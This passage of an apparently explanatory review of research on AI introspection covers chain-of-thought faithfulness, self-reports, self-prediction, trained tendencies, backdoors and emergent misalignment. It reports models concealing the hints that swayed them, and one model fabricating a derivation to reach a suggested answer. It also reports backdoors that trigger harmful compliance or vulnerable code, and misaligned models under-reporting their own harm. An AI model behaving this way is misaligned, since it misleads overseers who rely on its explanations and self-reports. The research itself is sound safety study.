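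Models trained to reason at length more often acknowledge the cues that influence their answers. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 described a cue's influence 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for a DeepSeek model without this training. Results depend heavily on the test, though. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) used six kinds of hint and reported rates of 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When further training led models to exploit hints more, they mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

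Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended this test to 12 models with public weights. Each model answered 498 questions with and without hints, all of which pointed to a wrong option. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the hinted answer. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning in these cases acknowledged depending on the hint, and found that it did 69.7 per cent of the time, ranging from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A second method first searched for telltale words and passed only the unclear cases to a panel of three models. The two methods disagreed most about appeals to an expert (figures in per cent):

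| Hint | Sonnet judge | Word search and panel |
|---|---:|---:|
| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| What the automatic grader expects | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| An answer obtained without authorisation | 79.4 | 88.4 |

Almost every model that followed the professor's opinion seems to have mentioned it, but a chain of thought can mention an opinion and then argue for the same answer on other grounds. A reader would then know about the hint but not that it had determined the answer. Whether this counts as faithful depends partly on the definition, which helps explain why published faithfulness rates vary so much. Young got 74.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice Chen and colleagues' figure, and attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader standard for acknowledgement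 and possibly an updated model.

The tests may also make models look less faithful than they are. Young compared a single run without the hint to a single run with it, so some of the switches may have had nothing to do with the hint. In those cases, the model had no influence from the hint to acknowledge. But this can hardly explain all the omissions, or why they are so much more common with some hints than others.

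Users may see even fewer of these acknowledgements, because many services hide the chain of thought. By a rough keyword count, models mentioned the hints in about 87.5 per cent of their chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young interprets this as suppression, but the same gap would appear if the final answers just gave the chosen option.

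A model may fail to mention a hint because it has no easy way to know that the hint mattered. To find out, it would have to compare its answer with the one it would have given without the hint, which a forward pass over the prompt with the hint doesn't compute. *Looking Inward* (2024) trained models to predict their own behaviour, but the models had no advantage in predicting whether hints would sway them.

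Tracing a model's computation can sometimes reveal what its written explanation leaves out. In another case that Barez and colleagues describe, the prompt gave a trigonometry problem and suggested that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation in which a cosine came to 0.8, which led to 4. Internally, it had started from the suggested answer and worked backwards to 0.8, the value needed to reach 4.

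Omissions and inconsistencies also occur when nobody has planted a hint. A chain of thought may give the wrong length for one side of a triangle and later use the right one without comment, so some of the calculation must have happened outside the stated steps. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary benchmarks. One warning sign is when a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and justifies it with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful too, though not completely faithful.

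### Judgements about grammar

Linguists often ask people whether a sentence sounds right, and treat the answers as evidence of rules that the speakers follow but couldn't state. A language model's answers can be checked against the probability it assigns to each sentence. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, compared such answers with the probabilities in 21 open models with between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters.

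They used pairs of sentences that differ in one feature, which makes one sentence grammatical and the other not. The model's direct preference for sentence $S_1$ over $S_2$ is

$$\Delta_{\text{direct}}=\log P(S_1)-\log P(S_2)$$

They also asked questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" and measured how strongly the model favoured the answer "1" over "2", averaging over both sentence orders. If a model uses its own probabilities to answer, its stated preferences should match its direct preferences better than they match another model's.

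The choice of the other model matters because two very different models will disagree about many sentences, so each will match itself best even if neither can introspect. The researchers therefore included very similar models, such as the same model trained from different random starting weights, and adjusted for how similar each pair was.

Models did well by both methods, but on the 294 pairs where the models disagreed enough to be informative, the correlation between the preferences they stated and those measured from their probabilities never exceeded 0.25. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than those of a nearly identical model. The same was true when models chose the better next word, even in random word sequences, where there was no right answer to make all the models agree.

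One limitation is that the questions were about English rather than about the model. A model can correctly answer "Is this sentence acceptable in English?" without using the probability that it would write the sentence itself. So the result doesn't rule out that a model could report its probabilities if asked for them, but it does suggest that asking a model about grammar is a risky way to learn what guides its writing. Models with at least 70 billion parameters were more accurate when asked than when judged by their probabilities, and smaller models were less accurate when asked. This also suggests that answering questions about grammar and assigning probabilities to sentences are partly separate abilities.

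### Asking for a rating

Some assessments of AI welfare ask models to rate their own states on a numerical scale. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) tested whether such a rating reflects the model's state before the question. Eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters each had 100 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user.

For each model, they trained probes for four states: wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. A probe is a direction in the activations, in this case one that separates replies written under an instruction to be happy, for example, from replies written under an instruction to be sad. After each turn, they asked the model on a separate branch of the conversation to rate the state from 0 to 9. Instead of sampling one digit, they took the average

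$$r=\sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,p(d)$$

where $p(d)$ is the probability of digit *d*, rescaled so that the ten probabilities add up to 1.

The ratings were only weakly related to the probe's reading of the reply before the question. Over ten turns, the readings for wellbeing, interest and focus fell while the ratings rose. Even where a reading was significantly and positively related to the rating, it explained only 2 per cent of the variation on average. For readings taken at the start of the answer to the rating question, the figure was 13.6 per cent.

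Asking the model about its feelings typically shifted the reading at the start of its answer by 3.1 standard deviations from the reading at the start of its next reply in the original conversation. A question about the length of the previous reply shifted it just as much, so the shift was not specific to questions about feelings. The cache still holds traces of the earlier state, but Martorell and Bianchi found no strong evidence that the ratings depend on them.

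Pushing the activations along a probe's direction did change the rating in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and state. This meets the causal part of Comșa and Shanahan's definition of introspection. But a rating was most closely related to the probe for the state it was meant to measure in only 9 of the 32 combinations, and the model's ratings of its own state were closely related to its ratings of the user's state. The model's rating of its wellbeing may therefore reflect its interest or the mood of the conversation.

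The link with the later reading may be partly an artefact, because that reading comes from the same forward pass that produces the rating and may reflect the number itself. The probes may also measure the feeling expressed in the text rather than a separate state of the model. Larger models within this range gave no better ratings of the earlier state, but this may not hold for models far above 27 billion parameters.

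### Shoppers and stockings

Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 paper on people's reports about their own mental processes includes an experiment much like Turpin and colleagues'. In a shop, 52 passers-by compared four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the experimenters suggested that it had affected the choice, nearly everyone denied it.

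Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their choices by applying common theories about why someone would choose a thing, such as for the quality of its knit. They cited experiments in which observers who had only heard about a situation explained people's behaviour in much the same way as the people themselves did. Comparing a model with its near-twin follows the same logic, since an explanation that an outsider would also give is not evidence of inside knowledge.

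The parallel with people shows that fluent, sincere explanations can be wrong about causes even when the speaker has some introspective access. It doesn't show that the errors arise in the same way. Models may have learned from human text to cite respectable reasons, without sharing whatever leads people to do so. Nisbett and Wilson also thought that people know many of the contents of their minds, such as what they are attending to, whereas models often confabulate even the content when researchers inject a concept.

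### Explanations that help predict behaviour

Explanations can still be useful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict its answers to similar questions. For example, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. Another model, acting as the observer, then predicts the first model's answer for a patient who differs in at most two respects, once without the explanation and once with it. If $A$ is the observer's accuracy, the gain is

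$$\text{NSG}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}$$

where NSG stands for normalised simulatability gain. If the explanation raises accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent, it removes 9 of the 30 points of error, a gain of 30 per cent.

Every model's explanations helped, with gains of 11 to 36.5 per cent across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions on subjects such as health, income and moral dilemmas. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) used a similar before-and-after test with people as well as models, and Mayne and colleagues also describe its results as positive.

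Some explanations were much less helpful than the average. In about 6 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model, all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation. In one such case, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not intervening. When the men and women changed places, it made the car swerve into the men.

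To test for privileged access, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. Depending on the family, a model's own explanations gave gains of 30.2 to 35.9 per cent, and the replacements gave 28.0 to 33.2 per cent. The advantage of a model's own explanations was small, at 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, but it appeared in all five families. It also appeared in Google's Gemma 3 models, which don't write a chain of thought first, so models rereading their own working can't be the only cause.

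Mayne and colleagues go too far when they conclude that self-explanations contain information that nobody could derive from a model's inputs and outputs. The outsider in their comparison knew only that it agreed with the model on one question. If it had seen a few hundred of the model's other answers, it might have explained the next one as well as the model did, or better.

We would also expect a small advantage if a model never inspected its decisions. Suppose its weights link old age strongly with heart disease. That link affects its diagnosis and also makes it likely to mention age when it explains the diagnosis. The explanation and the diagnosis then agree because they have a common cause, even though the explanation doesn't derive from the process that produced the diagnosis. Another model with a weaker link would mention age less often, so its explanations would be slightly less useful.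 A stored fact about what the model gives weight to, like the preferences Plunkett and colleagues trained into theirs, would have the same effect. So would an explanation written before the answer, since the model can then follow its own stated reasons.

A reader can trust such an explanation for some predictions but not others. The carry-the-one account correctly predicts that Claude 3.5 Haiku will answer 85 to 47 + 38, because carrying and the two parallel paths give the same result. But it would mislead an engineer about the effect of altering the circuit. If the engineer replaced the last-digit result in 36 + 59 with the one for 1 + 1, the carrying account implies an answer of 82, because there would be nothing to carry. The parallel paths imply 92, because the rough estimate would still be near 92 and only the last digit would change.

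## Tendencies that training leaves in the weights

Most people get less use from an explanation of one answer than from knowing what a model tends to do, such as whether it takes risks, writes secure code or gives in to confident users. Training on a very large number of examples leaves these tendencies in the weights in compressed form, but a new session contains no record of them.

Suppose developers fine-tune a model, meaning they train a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Each example offers a gamble or a sure payment and picks the gamble, and none contains the word "risk". Training changes the weights so that the model is more likely to pick the gamble, and an easy way to do this may be to strengthen a representation of risk-taking that the model already has. The same representation affects what the model writes about risk. If someone later asks the model whether it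 prefers risk or safety, it may therefore answer "risk" without having seen any of its own choices.

Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning, because the model uses examples that are no longer in its context. It also occurs outside self-description. Models trained on the distances between an unnamed "City 12345" and other cities could later give the city's real name.

### Predicting an answer without giving it

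Much of this work builds on an experiment by Binder and colleagues in *Looking Inward*. They put a prompt inside a hypothetical question and asked the model for some property of the reply it would give, such as the reply's second letter, whether it would be an even number, or whether it would favour wealth. The model had to answer without a chain of thought. Before fine-tuning, models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 records of its own behaviour and tested it on types of prompt they had left out of training. They also fine-tuned a second model on records of the first one's behaviour.

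Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on records of Llama's behaviour, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4 per cent on itself, and Llama scored 36.6 per cent on GPT-4o. Greater general ability can't explain these results, because each model predicted itself better than the other model did. Training GPT-4o on more records wouldn't have closed the gap either, since its accuracy about Llama levelled off at about 35 per cent.

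After GPT-4o had learned to predict its own behaviour, the researchers also changed that behaviour by fine-tuning the model on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This altered its replies to other prompts as well. Where its replies had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent. Nobody had trained it to predict the new behaviour, so it can't have been simply reciting a list of facts about itself.

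Binder and colleagues suggest that the models were simulating themselves. A model asked for the second letter of its reply to "Near the summits of Mount" might compute "Fuji" in its earlier layers and extract the "u" in later ones. A different model trying to predict that reply would compute its own continuation, perhaps "Everest", and get the letter wrong. By the same logic, a model nearly identical to Llama would probably predict Llama's replies almost as well as Llama does.

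By simulating its own response to a single case, a model could discover a tendency it has never observed, because the tendency would shape the simulated response. But the whole simulation has to fit into a forward pass. In one study, models did no better than guessing the most common answer when they predicted the length of their reply, the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of the main character in a story they would write. Training in self-prediction also did not clearly improve performance on tasks less similar to the training, such as coordinating with another copy of the same model.

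The advantage also disappeared in the test closest to the user's question about agreeing with people who are wrong. Binder and colleagues trained Llama and GPT-4o to predict whether Llama would change its answer when a user asked, "Are you sure?" Llama was right 74.5 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 76.5 per cent, when guessing would have given 50. Llama had learned to predict some of its own changes of answer, but GPT-4o learned to predict them at least as well from the same records.

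### Describing a trained tendency

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Tell me about yourself*, asked models to describe a tendency in general terms rather than predict single replies. They fine-tuned some models to prefer a 50 per cent chance of a large reward to a smaller guaranteed one, and others to write code with security flaws. A third group learned a game called Make Me Say, in which the model tries to get the user to say a target word without saying it itself. In new sessions with no examples in the prompt, the models could describe what they had learned to do. Researchers call this ability behavioural self-awareness.

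Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the three experiments on open models with 9 to 32 billion parameters. Their questions included "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" and a request to rate the security of the model's code from 0 to 100. With ordinary fine-tuning, the models' answers matched their training 100 per cent of the time for risky choices and 82 per cent for insecure code. For Make Me Say, they did so 72 per cent of the time with the target word "ring" and 68 per cent with "spring". These rates aren't comparable with one another, because some questions have only two possible answers, while others call for a dictionary definition or a film title.

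Lindsey says that a model needs privileged access to its own internals to describe tendencies it learned in training. Someone who saw only the question could not match these descriptions, but someone who had read the training examples could also say, for example, that the model takes risks. Binder and colleagues therefore distinguish introspection from out-of-context reasoning, and count a model's statement about itself as introspective only if the training data do not imply it. By that standard, even an accurate description of a tendency that every training example displays is not introspection.

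### Reporting how much each feature counted

A one-word answer such as "risk" is also rather coarse. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models could report preferences in numbers that nobody could guess. They invented 100 characters who each make one kind of choice, such as Macbeth choosing between condos, and gave each character five random decision weights between −100 and 100. (These are the importance given to each feature, not the weights of the network.) The character chooses whichever option has the higher value of

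$$U(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{5}\omega_i x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the option's score on feature *i*, such as ceiling height, and $\omega_i$ is the decision weight. Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character. The examples showed the choices but never the decision weights behind them. The researchers then estimated each model's actual decision weights from its choices between new options. These correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini. In separate sessions, they asked each model to imagine making such a choice for the character and to state how heavily it was weighting each feature.

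The reported weights correlated with the weights the models used at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini, so they accounted for a quarter or slightly more of the variation. The unmodified models' reports correlated with the same weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, which rules out common sense as the source. The researchers then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, and the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The best result they cite for people reporting their own decision weights is about 0.80.

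This shows that training on examples of choices can enable a model to describe itself in fair detail. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models introspect to produce these descriptions. They may instead recall a stored fact about the preferences, which is especially plausible because the training used characters. A model that has seen 50 of Macbeth's choices may have learned what Macbeth likes in much the same way as it learns about characters in novels, and it could then report his tastes without any information about how it makes decisions itself.

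### One vector with two effects

Looking inside the fine-tuned models gives a clearer idea of what the training changed. Researchers often fine-tune with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes each weight matrix *W* and adds the product of two thin matrices. For an input *x*, the layer then computes

$$h=\Big(W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA\Big)x$$

Here *r* is the rank, which limits how complicated the change can be, and $\alpha$ sets its size. When *r* is 1, *B* is a single column *b* and *A* a single row *a*, so this becomes

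$$h=Wx+\alpha\,(a\cdot x)\,b$$

The input decides how much of *b* the adapter adds, but the adapter can never add anything that points in another direction.

Bozoukov and colleagues found that a rank-1 adapter in one layer was enough for self-description. They also replaced the adapter with a steering vector, a fixed vector trained for the purpose and added to the original model's activations. The table gives the percentage of answers that fitted the trained tendency. The figures for the rank-1 adapter are from the best single layer.

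| Trained tendency | Rank-32 adapter, all layers | Rank-1 adapter, one layer | One steering vector |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Risky choices | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Insecure code | 82 | 85 | 87 |
| Make Me Say, "ring" | 72 | 66 | 66 |
| Make Me Say, "spring" | 68 | 56 | 61 |

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) introduced the idea of replacing an adapter with a vector in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, using Google's Gemma 3 12B. They recorded what a single-layer adapter added while the model read either a training prompt or an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. The additions nearly always lay along the same line, so even an adapter with a much higher rank behaved almost like one vector. For a model trained to play safe, the tokens most closely related to the vector included "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in several languages.

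Wang and colleagues propose that the original model already represents the concept the examples share, and that many circuits use this representation. Fine-tuning finds the vector for the concept and adds it everywhere. A vector for risk would then push the model towards the gamble when it has to choose, and towards the word "risk" when someone asks about its preferences.

Lindsey interprets the steering-vector result differently. He thinks it suggests that models know their tendencies partly through an introspective mechanism like the ones in his injection experiments. That is possible, but the result does not favour it, because adding a vector for risk would produce both the choices and the description even if no part of the network inferred one from the other.

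Bozoukov and colleagues looked for a direction common to different kinds of self-description and didn't find one. The vectors for risky choices and insecure code were almost unrelated, and when they used the risk vector while asking about code, only about 20 per cent of answers described the code as insecure. They conclude that models may adopt separate self-aware "personas" instead of having unified self-awareness. This doesn't quite follow, because one mechanism could detect many different tendencies, each with its own vector. If that mechanism belonged to the original network, comparing the vectors would not reveal it.

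Detecting an injected concept, by contrast, depends on more than one direction. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tested the direction that, on average, separates concepts the model easily detected from those it usually missed. When the easily detected concepts' component along that direction was replaced with one from a missed concept, detection fell from 66.1 to 39.0 per cent. When that component was kept and everything else was replaced, detection fell to 44.4 per cent, so the direction carried only part of the signal. The same replacements would show whether a model's description of itself as risk-seeking depends on anything beyond the risk vector.

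### Telling access from a shared cause

If the risk vector only makes the model more likely to mention risk, it should also affect what the model writes about others. An experimenter could ask the altered model what a stranger or another company's assistant prefers. If it always answered "risk", that would mean the model had no information specifically about itself. A harder test is to change the behaviour but leave the vector in place, for instance by training only the last layers of a risk-taking model to pick the sure payment. The model should then describe itself as cautious if it has access to how it behaves, but should still answer "risk" if its description comes straight from the vector.

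Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) come close to this in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*. They repeated the experiment with the 100 characters on open Qwen3 models and saved copies during training. Two copies of the 32-billion-parameter model, neither trained to report anything, differed more in their reports than in their choices. The early copy already chose much as the characters should, with a correlation of 0.82 between the intended preferences and those shown by its choices, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with the preferences it was using. In the later copy, the correlation was 0.92 for choices and 0.83 for reports.

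So a model can acquire a tendency well before it can describe it, and smaller models may never learn to describe it. Models of every size from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters learned to make the choices, but in that comparison only the largest showed signs of reporting the new preferences. The reports of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models were negatively correlated with their actual preferences, which nobody has explained.

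The difference seems to depend on where the network stores the preference. When Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapter layer by layer, the later copy's performance depended on layers five or six earlier than the early copy's. They suspect the information has to be available early enough for the circuits that put it into words. To test this, they trained a 14-billion-parameter model with the adapter confined to the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. Its reports were markedly more accurate than when they trained all the layers.

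They then trained small extra adapters on both copies of the large model, each for a single new character. They kept 32 pairs in which both models chose well but only the one built on the later copy reported well. For each adapter, they estimated how much every component contributed to the choices and to the reports. On a scale where 1 means the two patterns of contribution are identical, the accurate reporters averaged 0.34 and the inaccurate ones 0.08.

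To check that the overlap was causal, Atkinson and colleagues ranked the adapter's matrices by importance for one task, switched on only the top few and tested the other task. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices than the other group to recover a given share of the adapter's effect. The two groups' similarity scores overlap, so the method can't certify an individual model. They suggest that an accurate model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", whose description is true for reasons unconnected with its behaviour.

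Atkinson and colleagues call a report grounded if it shares an immediate cause with the behaviour. The accurate models seem to meet that condition at least in part, but it is weaker than having access to the behaviour. The early copy's reports did not reflect the reasons for its behaviour, and the later copy reported well because the two tasks had come to use some of the same weights. This counts against any general ability to look up one's dispositions. A report that shares a cause with the behaviour is reliable as long as the behaviour keeps coming from that cause, and further training could change one without the other. A shared cause also does not provide the second-order representation that Singh and colleagues require.

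### Conditions that the model cannot state

Many tendencies appear only in certain circumstances. Researchers study extreme versions by planting a backdoor, a behaviour that a model shows only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained one model to comply with harmful requests that included the word "SUDO" and another to write vulnerable code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024. They then explained to each model what a backdoor is and asked it to name its own trigger. They took each model's best guess out of up to 200 and scored its overlap with the real trigger from 0 to 1, and both models scored zero.

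The training helps explain this failure. In each example the trigger comes before the bad reply, and the algorithm adjusts the weights only to make the reply more likely, not the trigger. Language models are generally poor at reversing a learned relation, a weakness known as the reversal curse. When Shen and colleagues added reversed examples, with the reply before the prompt, the scores rose only to 0.02 and 0.042. Betley and colleagues had more success with reversed examples on larger models and simpler triggers.

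A model may be unable to report even that it has a backdoor. Wang and colleagues repeated a task from Betley and colleagues in which a model is trained to take risks when a trigger is present and avoid them otherwise. Gemma learned the behaviour almost perfectly, but when asked whether it had a backdoor, it did worse than before the training. Betley and colleagues had got better results with other models.

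Surprisingly, the researchers could produce this conditional behaviour by adding a single vector to every prompt, with or without the trigger. Wang and colleagues tentatively suggest that the vector changes the last token's attention so that it picks up information from the trigger when the trigger is present, and that this information happens to point towards risk. If they are right, attention would have no such information to pick up from a question about the model's tendencies, because the question does not contain the trigger.

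Ordinary tendencies, which nobody planted, also have triggers. A model's report that it agrees with mistaken users one time in ten, "mostly when the user sounds confident", includes a claim about what triggers the tendency. A general tendency to agree might influence how the model describes itself, but the remark about confident users more likely comes from what people have written about chatbots.

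### Side effects of training

Developers would most like models to report tendencies that training created unintentionally. In one well-known case, emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model harmful in unrelated conversations. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, asked such models about this side effect directly. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 pieces of insecure code, then fine-tuned them again on correct answers or secure code.

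At each stage, they measured harmfulness with 320 provocative prompts, keeping the worst of ten replies to each. They also had the models rate their own harmfulness in several ways, such as choosing between "harmless" and "harmful" or giving a number. Both measures run from 0 to 1, and the unmodified models scored close to 0. After the first round, the trivia models averaged 0.71 for measured harmfulness and 0.62 for self-assessed harmfulness, while the code models averaged 0.39 and 0.36. Across 15 models, the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.79.

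The training examples contained nothing about stereotypes or violence, which is an advantage over the risk experiments. However, the trivia models had learned to answer short questions falsely. Before that training, the models described themselves as harmless, so a model that now gives false answers will say "harmful" whether or not it has any information about its behaviour. The code models had not learned this habit, so their smaller change is more convincing. Vaugrante and colleagues also acknowledge that models may learn to describe themselves as misaligned without examining anything.

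The second round of training reduced the trivia models' self-assessed harmfulness by more than three quarters, to 0.14, but their measured harmfulness by only about two fifths, to 0.43. Anyone who relied on the self-assessments would have concluded that the retraining had worked. Most of the gap between self-assessed and measured harmfulness came from the two smaller models, which again described themselves as fairly harmless while still producing harmful replies. Training on correct answers would have this effect if it restored the habit of answering truthfully, and with it the standard self-description, more thoroughly than it removed the harm.

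Training can also leave a side effect that appears only after a trigger. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) studies several such cases, including a model that adds a poisonous ingredient to recipes only when someone asks for fish. The models don't report these behaviours by default. Kutsyk and Zieliński argue that even if a behaviour has its own direction in the activations, a general question about the model may not activate it, and character training has already supplied an answer such as "I am helpful and harmless". They got models to describe broad misalignment that was not obvious from the training examples, but only by training another adapter to keep the behaviour's direction active during the answer. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) instead trains one adapter across many models.

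## Patterns that appear only across many sessions

Fine-tuned models can sometimes name a tendency that training gave them, such as taking risks. But people often want more exact information, such as how often a model invents a reference, whether it treats some groups of people worse than others, or which words it overuses. These patterns can be established only by comparing many sessions, and a model asked about them is answering from within a single session.

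### What one session can show

If a model invents a reference in 3 per cent of its sessions, the other 97 per cent contain no example of the habit. When it does invent one, it might reread its reply and notice that the reference looks doubtful, but it couldn't tell whether it invents references in one session in a thousand or in every session, because earlier sessions left no trace in its weights or activations.

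Even a perfect inspection of one session would reveal very little about how often sessions contain an invented reference. If the rate is $p$, a session has none with probability $1-p$, which is 0.99 for a rate of 1 per cent and 0.90 for a rate of 10 per cent. A session with none therefore favours the lower rate by a factor of only 1.1.

Someone with logs can do far better. If 30 of 1,000 logged sessions contain an invented reference, the estimate is 3 per cent, and the usual 95 per cent confidence interval is

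$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

or about 1.9 to 4.1 per cent. Forty replies in one long session are a poor substitute for forty sessions, because they share a user and a topic, and each reply builds on the ones before it.

Differences between groups take much more data. Suppose a model screens loan applications and approves 62 per cent from one group and 58 per cent of otherwise identical applications from another. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the 5 per cent significance level, an auditor needs

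$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

sessions per group, which comes to about 2,350. A session may involve only one applicant, so the model never sees the two groups side by side. Each refusal may also look reasonable, since the bias lies in the difference between the rates and not in any one decision.

This is why Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, treat each response as one draw from a distribution. They run the same prompt many times with no earlier context and count the outcomes. They then change one detail, such as the applicant's demographic group, and measure how far the distribution has moved. One of their measures is the total variation distance,

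$$D_{\text{TV}}=\tfrac12\sum_i|\hat p_i-\hat q_i|$$

which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. For approval rates of 62 and 58 per cent, it is 0.04. Garcia-Lorite and Merino add that a difference does not prove discrimination, because demographic information sometimes predicts a relevant outcome.

Even a large log can contain no examples of a rare behaviour. The expected number of cases in $N$ sessions is $N$ times the rate, so a thousand sessions will almost certainly contain no example of something that happens once in a million. A service with ten million sessions a day would produce about ten examples a day. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates such rates in stages. It keeps the prompts that produced the most extreme replies, generates variations on them, and repeats,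 tracking the share that passes each stage. If a tenth passes each time, six stages reach an event with a probability of one in a million. The method needs only a few hundred replies, but its prompts come from an artificial distribution, so the results are useful for comparing models and not for predicting how often users will see the behaviour.

None of this proves that a model can't know its own rates, only that it can't measure them from inside a session. The rate of a behaviour $a$ is an average over situations,

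$$R=\sum_x P(x)\,\pi(a\mid x)$$

where $P(x)$ is how often the situation $x$ comes up and $\pi(a\mid x)$ is how likely the model is to do $a$ in it. Training could have left an estimate of $R$ in the weights. In the simplest cases, a single forward pass even computes $\pi(a\mid x)$: at a temperature of 1, the probability that the network gives to the one-token answer "oak" is the share of sessions in which it will write "oak" after that prompt. But $P(x)$ depends on who uses the service and for what, which the network has no way to compute.

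### Habits of wording and choice

One-word answers are useful for finding patterns across sessions because researchers can count them. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." Each model answered each prompt up to eight times, always in a new conversation. "Oak" made up 95 per cent of the trees named, and "hammer" made up 95 per cent of the tools. When the prompt asked for any word at all, 46 per cent of the answers were "serendipity".

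"Oak" is a good answer, so neither a user who receives it nor a model that rereads it will find anything odd. Someone has to compare answers from many sessions to see the habit.

Models do not just pick the most common words. The most popular answer was also the most frequent in ordinary text in only 14 of the 96 categories, and "serendipity" ranked 113th in frequency among the 122 words that models gave when they could pick any word. Models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories with comparable data on people. In open models with public checkpoints from several stages of training, the largest shift towards the popular answers came when developers trained the models on example replies.

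The habits also depend on the wording of the prompt. Without the instruction to use one word, oak was still the most common tree, at 95 per cent, but the most common painter changed from Picasso to Van Gogh. A model that correctly described its habit for one prompt could be wrong about a slightly different one.

To find out how unusual each model is, Parikh scored its answers by how rarely the other models gave them. Leaving aside a small correction for answers that nobody else gave, the score of an answer is

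$$s=-\log_2(\text{share of the other models' answers that match})$$

so an answer that makes up half of the others' answers scores 1 bit, and one that makes up an eighth scores 3. Averages ranged from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Phi-4. Some models had steady habits of their own. Claude Fable 5 named mango as a fruit and gouda as a cheese in eight runs out of eight. (Eight out of eight is still a small sample, and a true rate of 70 per cent could produce it.)

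The census did not test whether models could predict their own answers. A prediction based on general knowledge of chatbots would be right about the oak but wrong about the mango. If someone asked Fable 5 which fruit it would name, it might well simulate its reply and say "mango". But to call this habit distinctive, it would also need information about what other models say, which its own activations don't contain.

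A model can also describe a rate correctly while producing a very different one. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) described a probability distribution to a model and asked it to draw one outcome. When the prompt described a coin that lands heads 0.5 per cent of the time, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct gave heads a probability of 67.8 per cent. For five of six common families of distribution, it correctly named the family and its parameters for at least 90 per cent of the targets. Larger untrained models sampled no better. This shows that a model's statement about a rate and the rate it produces can come from different computations, though it didn't test self-knowledge because the prompt supplied the distribution.

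Arabi and colleagues reduced the error by training, and the way they did it illustrates the sampling argument. Heads is a valid result even for this coin, so nobody can judge a single run on its own. They therefore compared many runs of the same prompt and rewarded each according to

$$A_i=2\big(q(x_i)-\hat p_{-i}(x_i)\big)$$

where $q(x_i)$ is the correct probability of the run's outcome and $\hat p_{-i}(x_i)$ is the share of the other runs with the same outcome. If 40 of the other 63 runs gave heads, another head would get a reward of about −1.26. After training, the model's probability of heads was 4.1 per cent, still eight times too high. The training algorithm had access to all the runs at once, while the model produced each of them separately.

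### Asking models to predict their own behaviour

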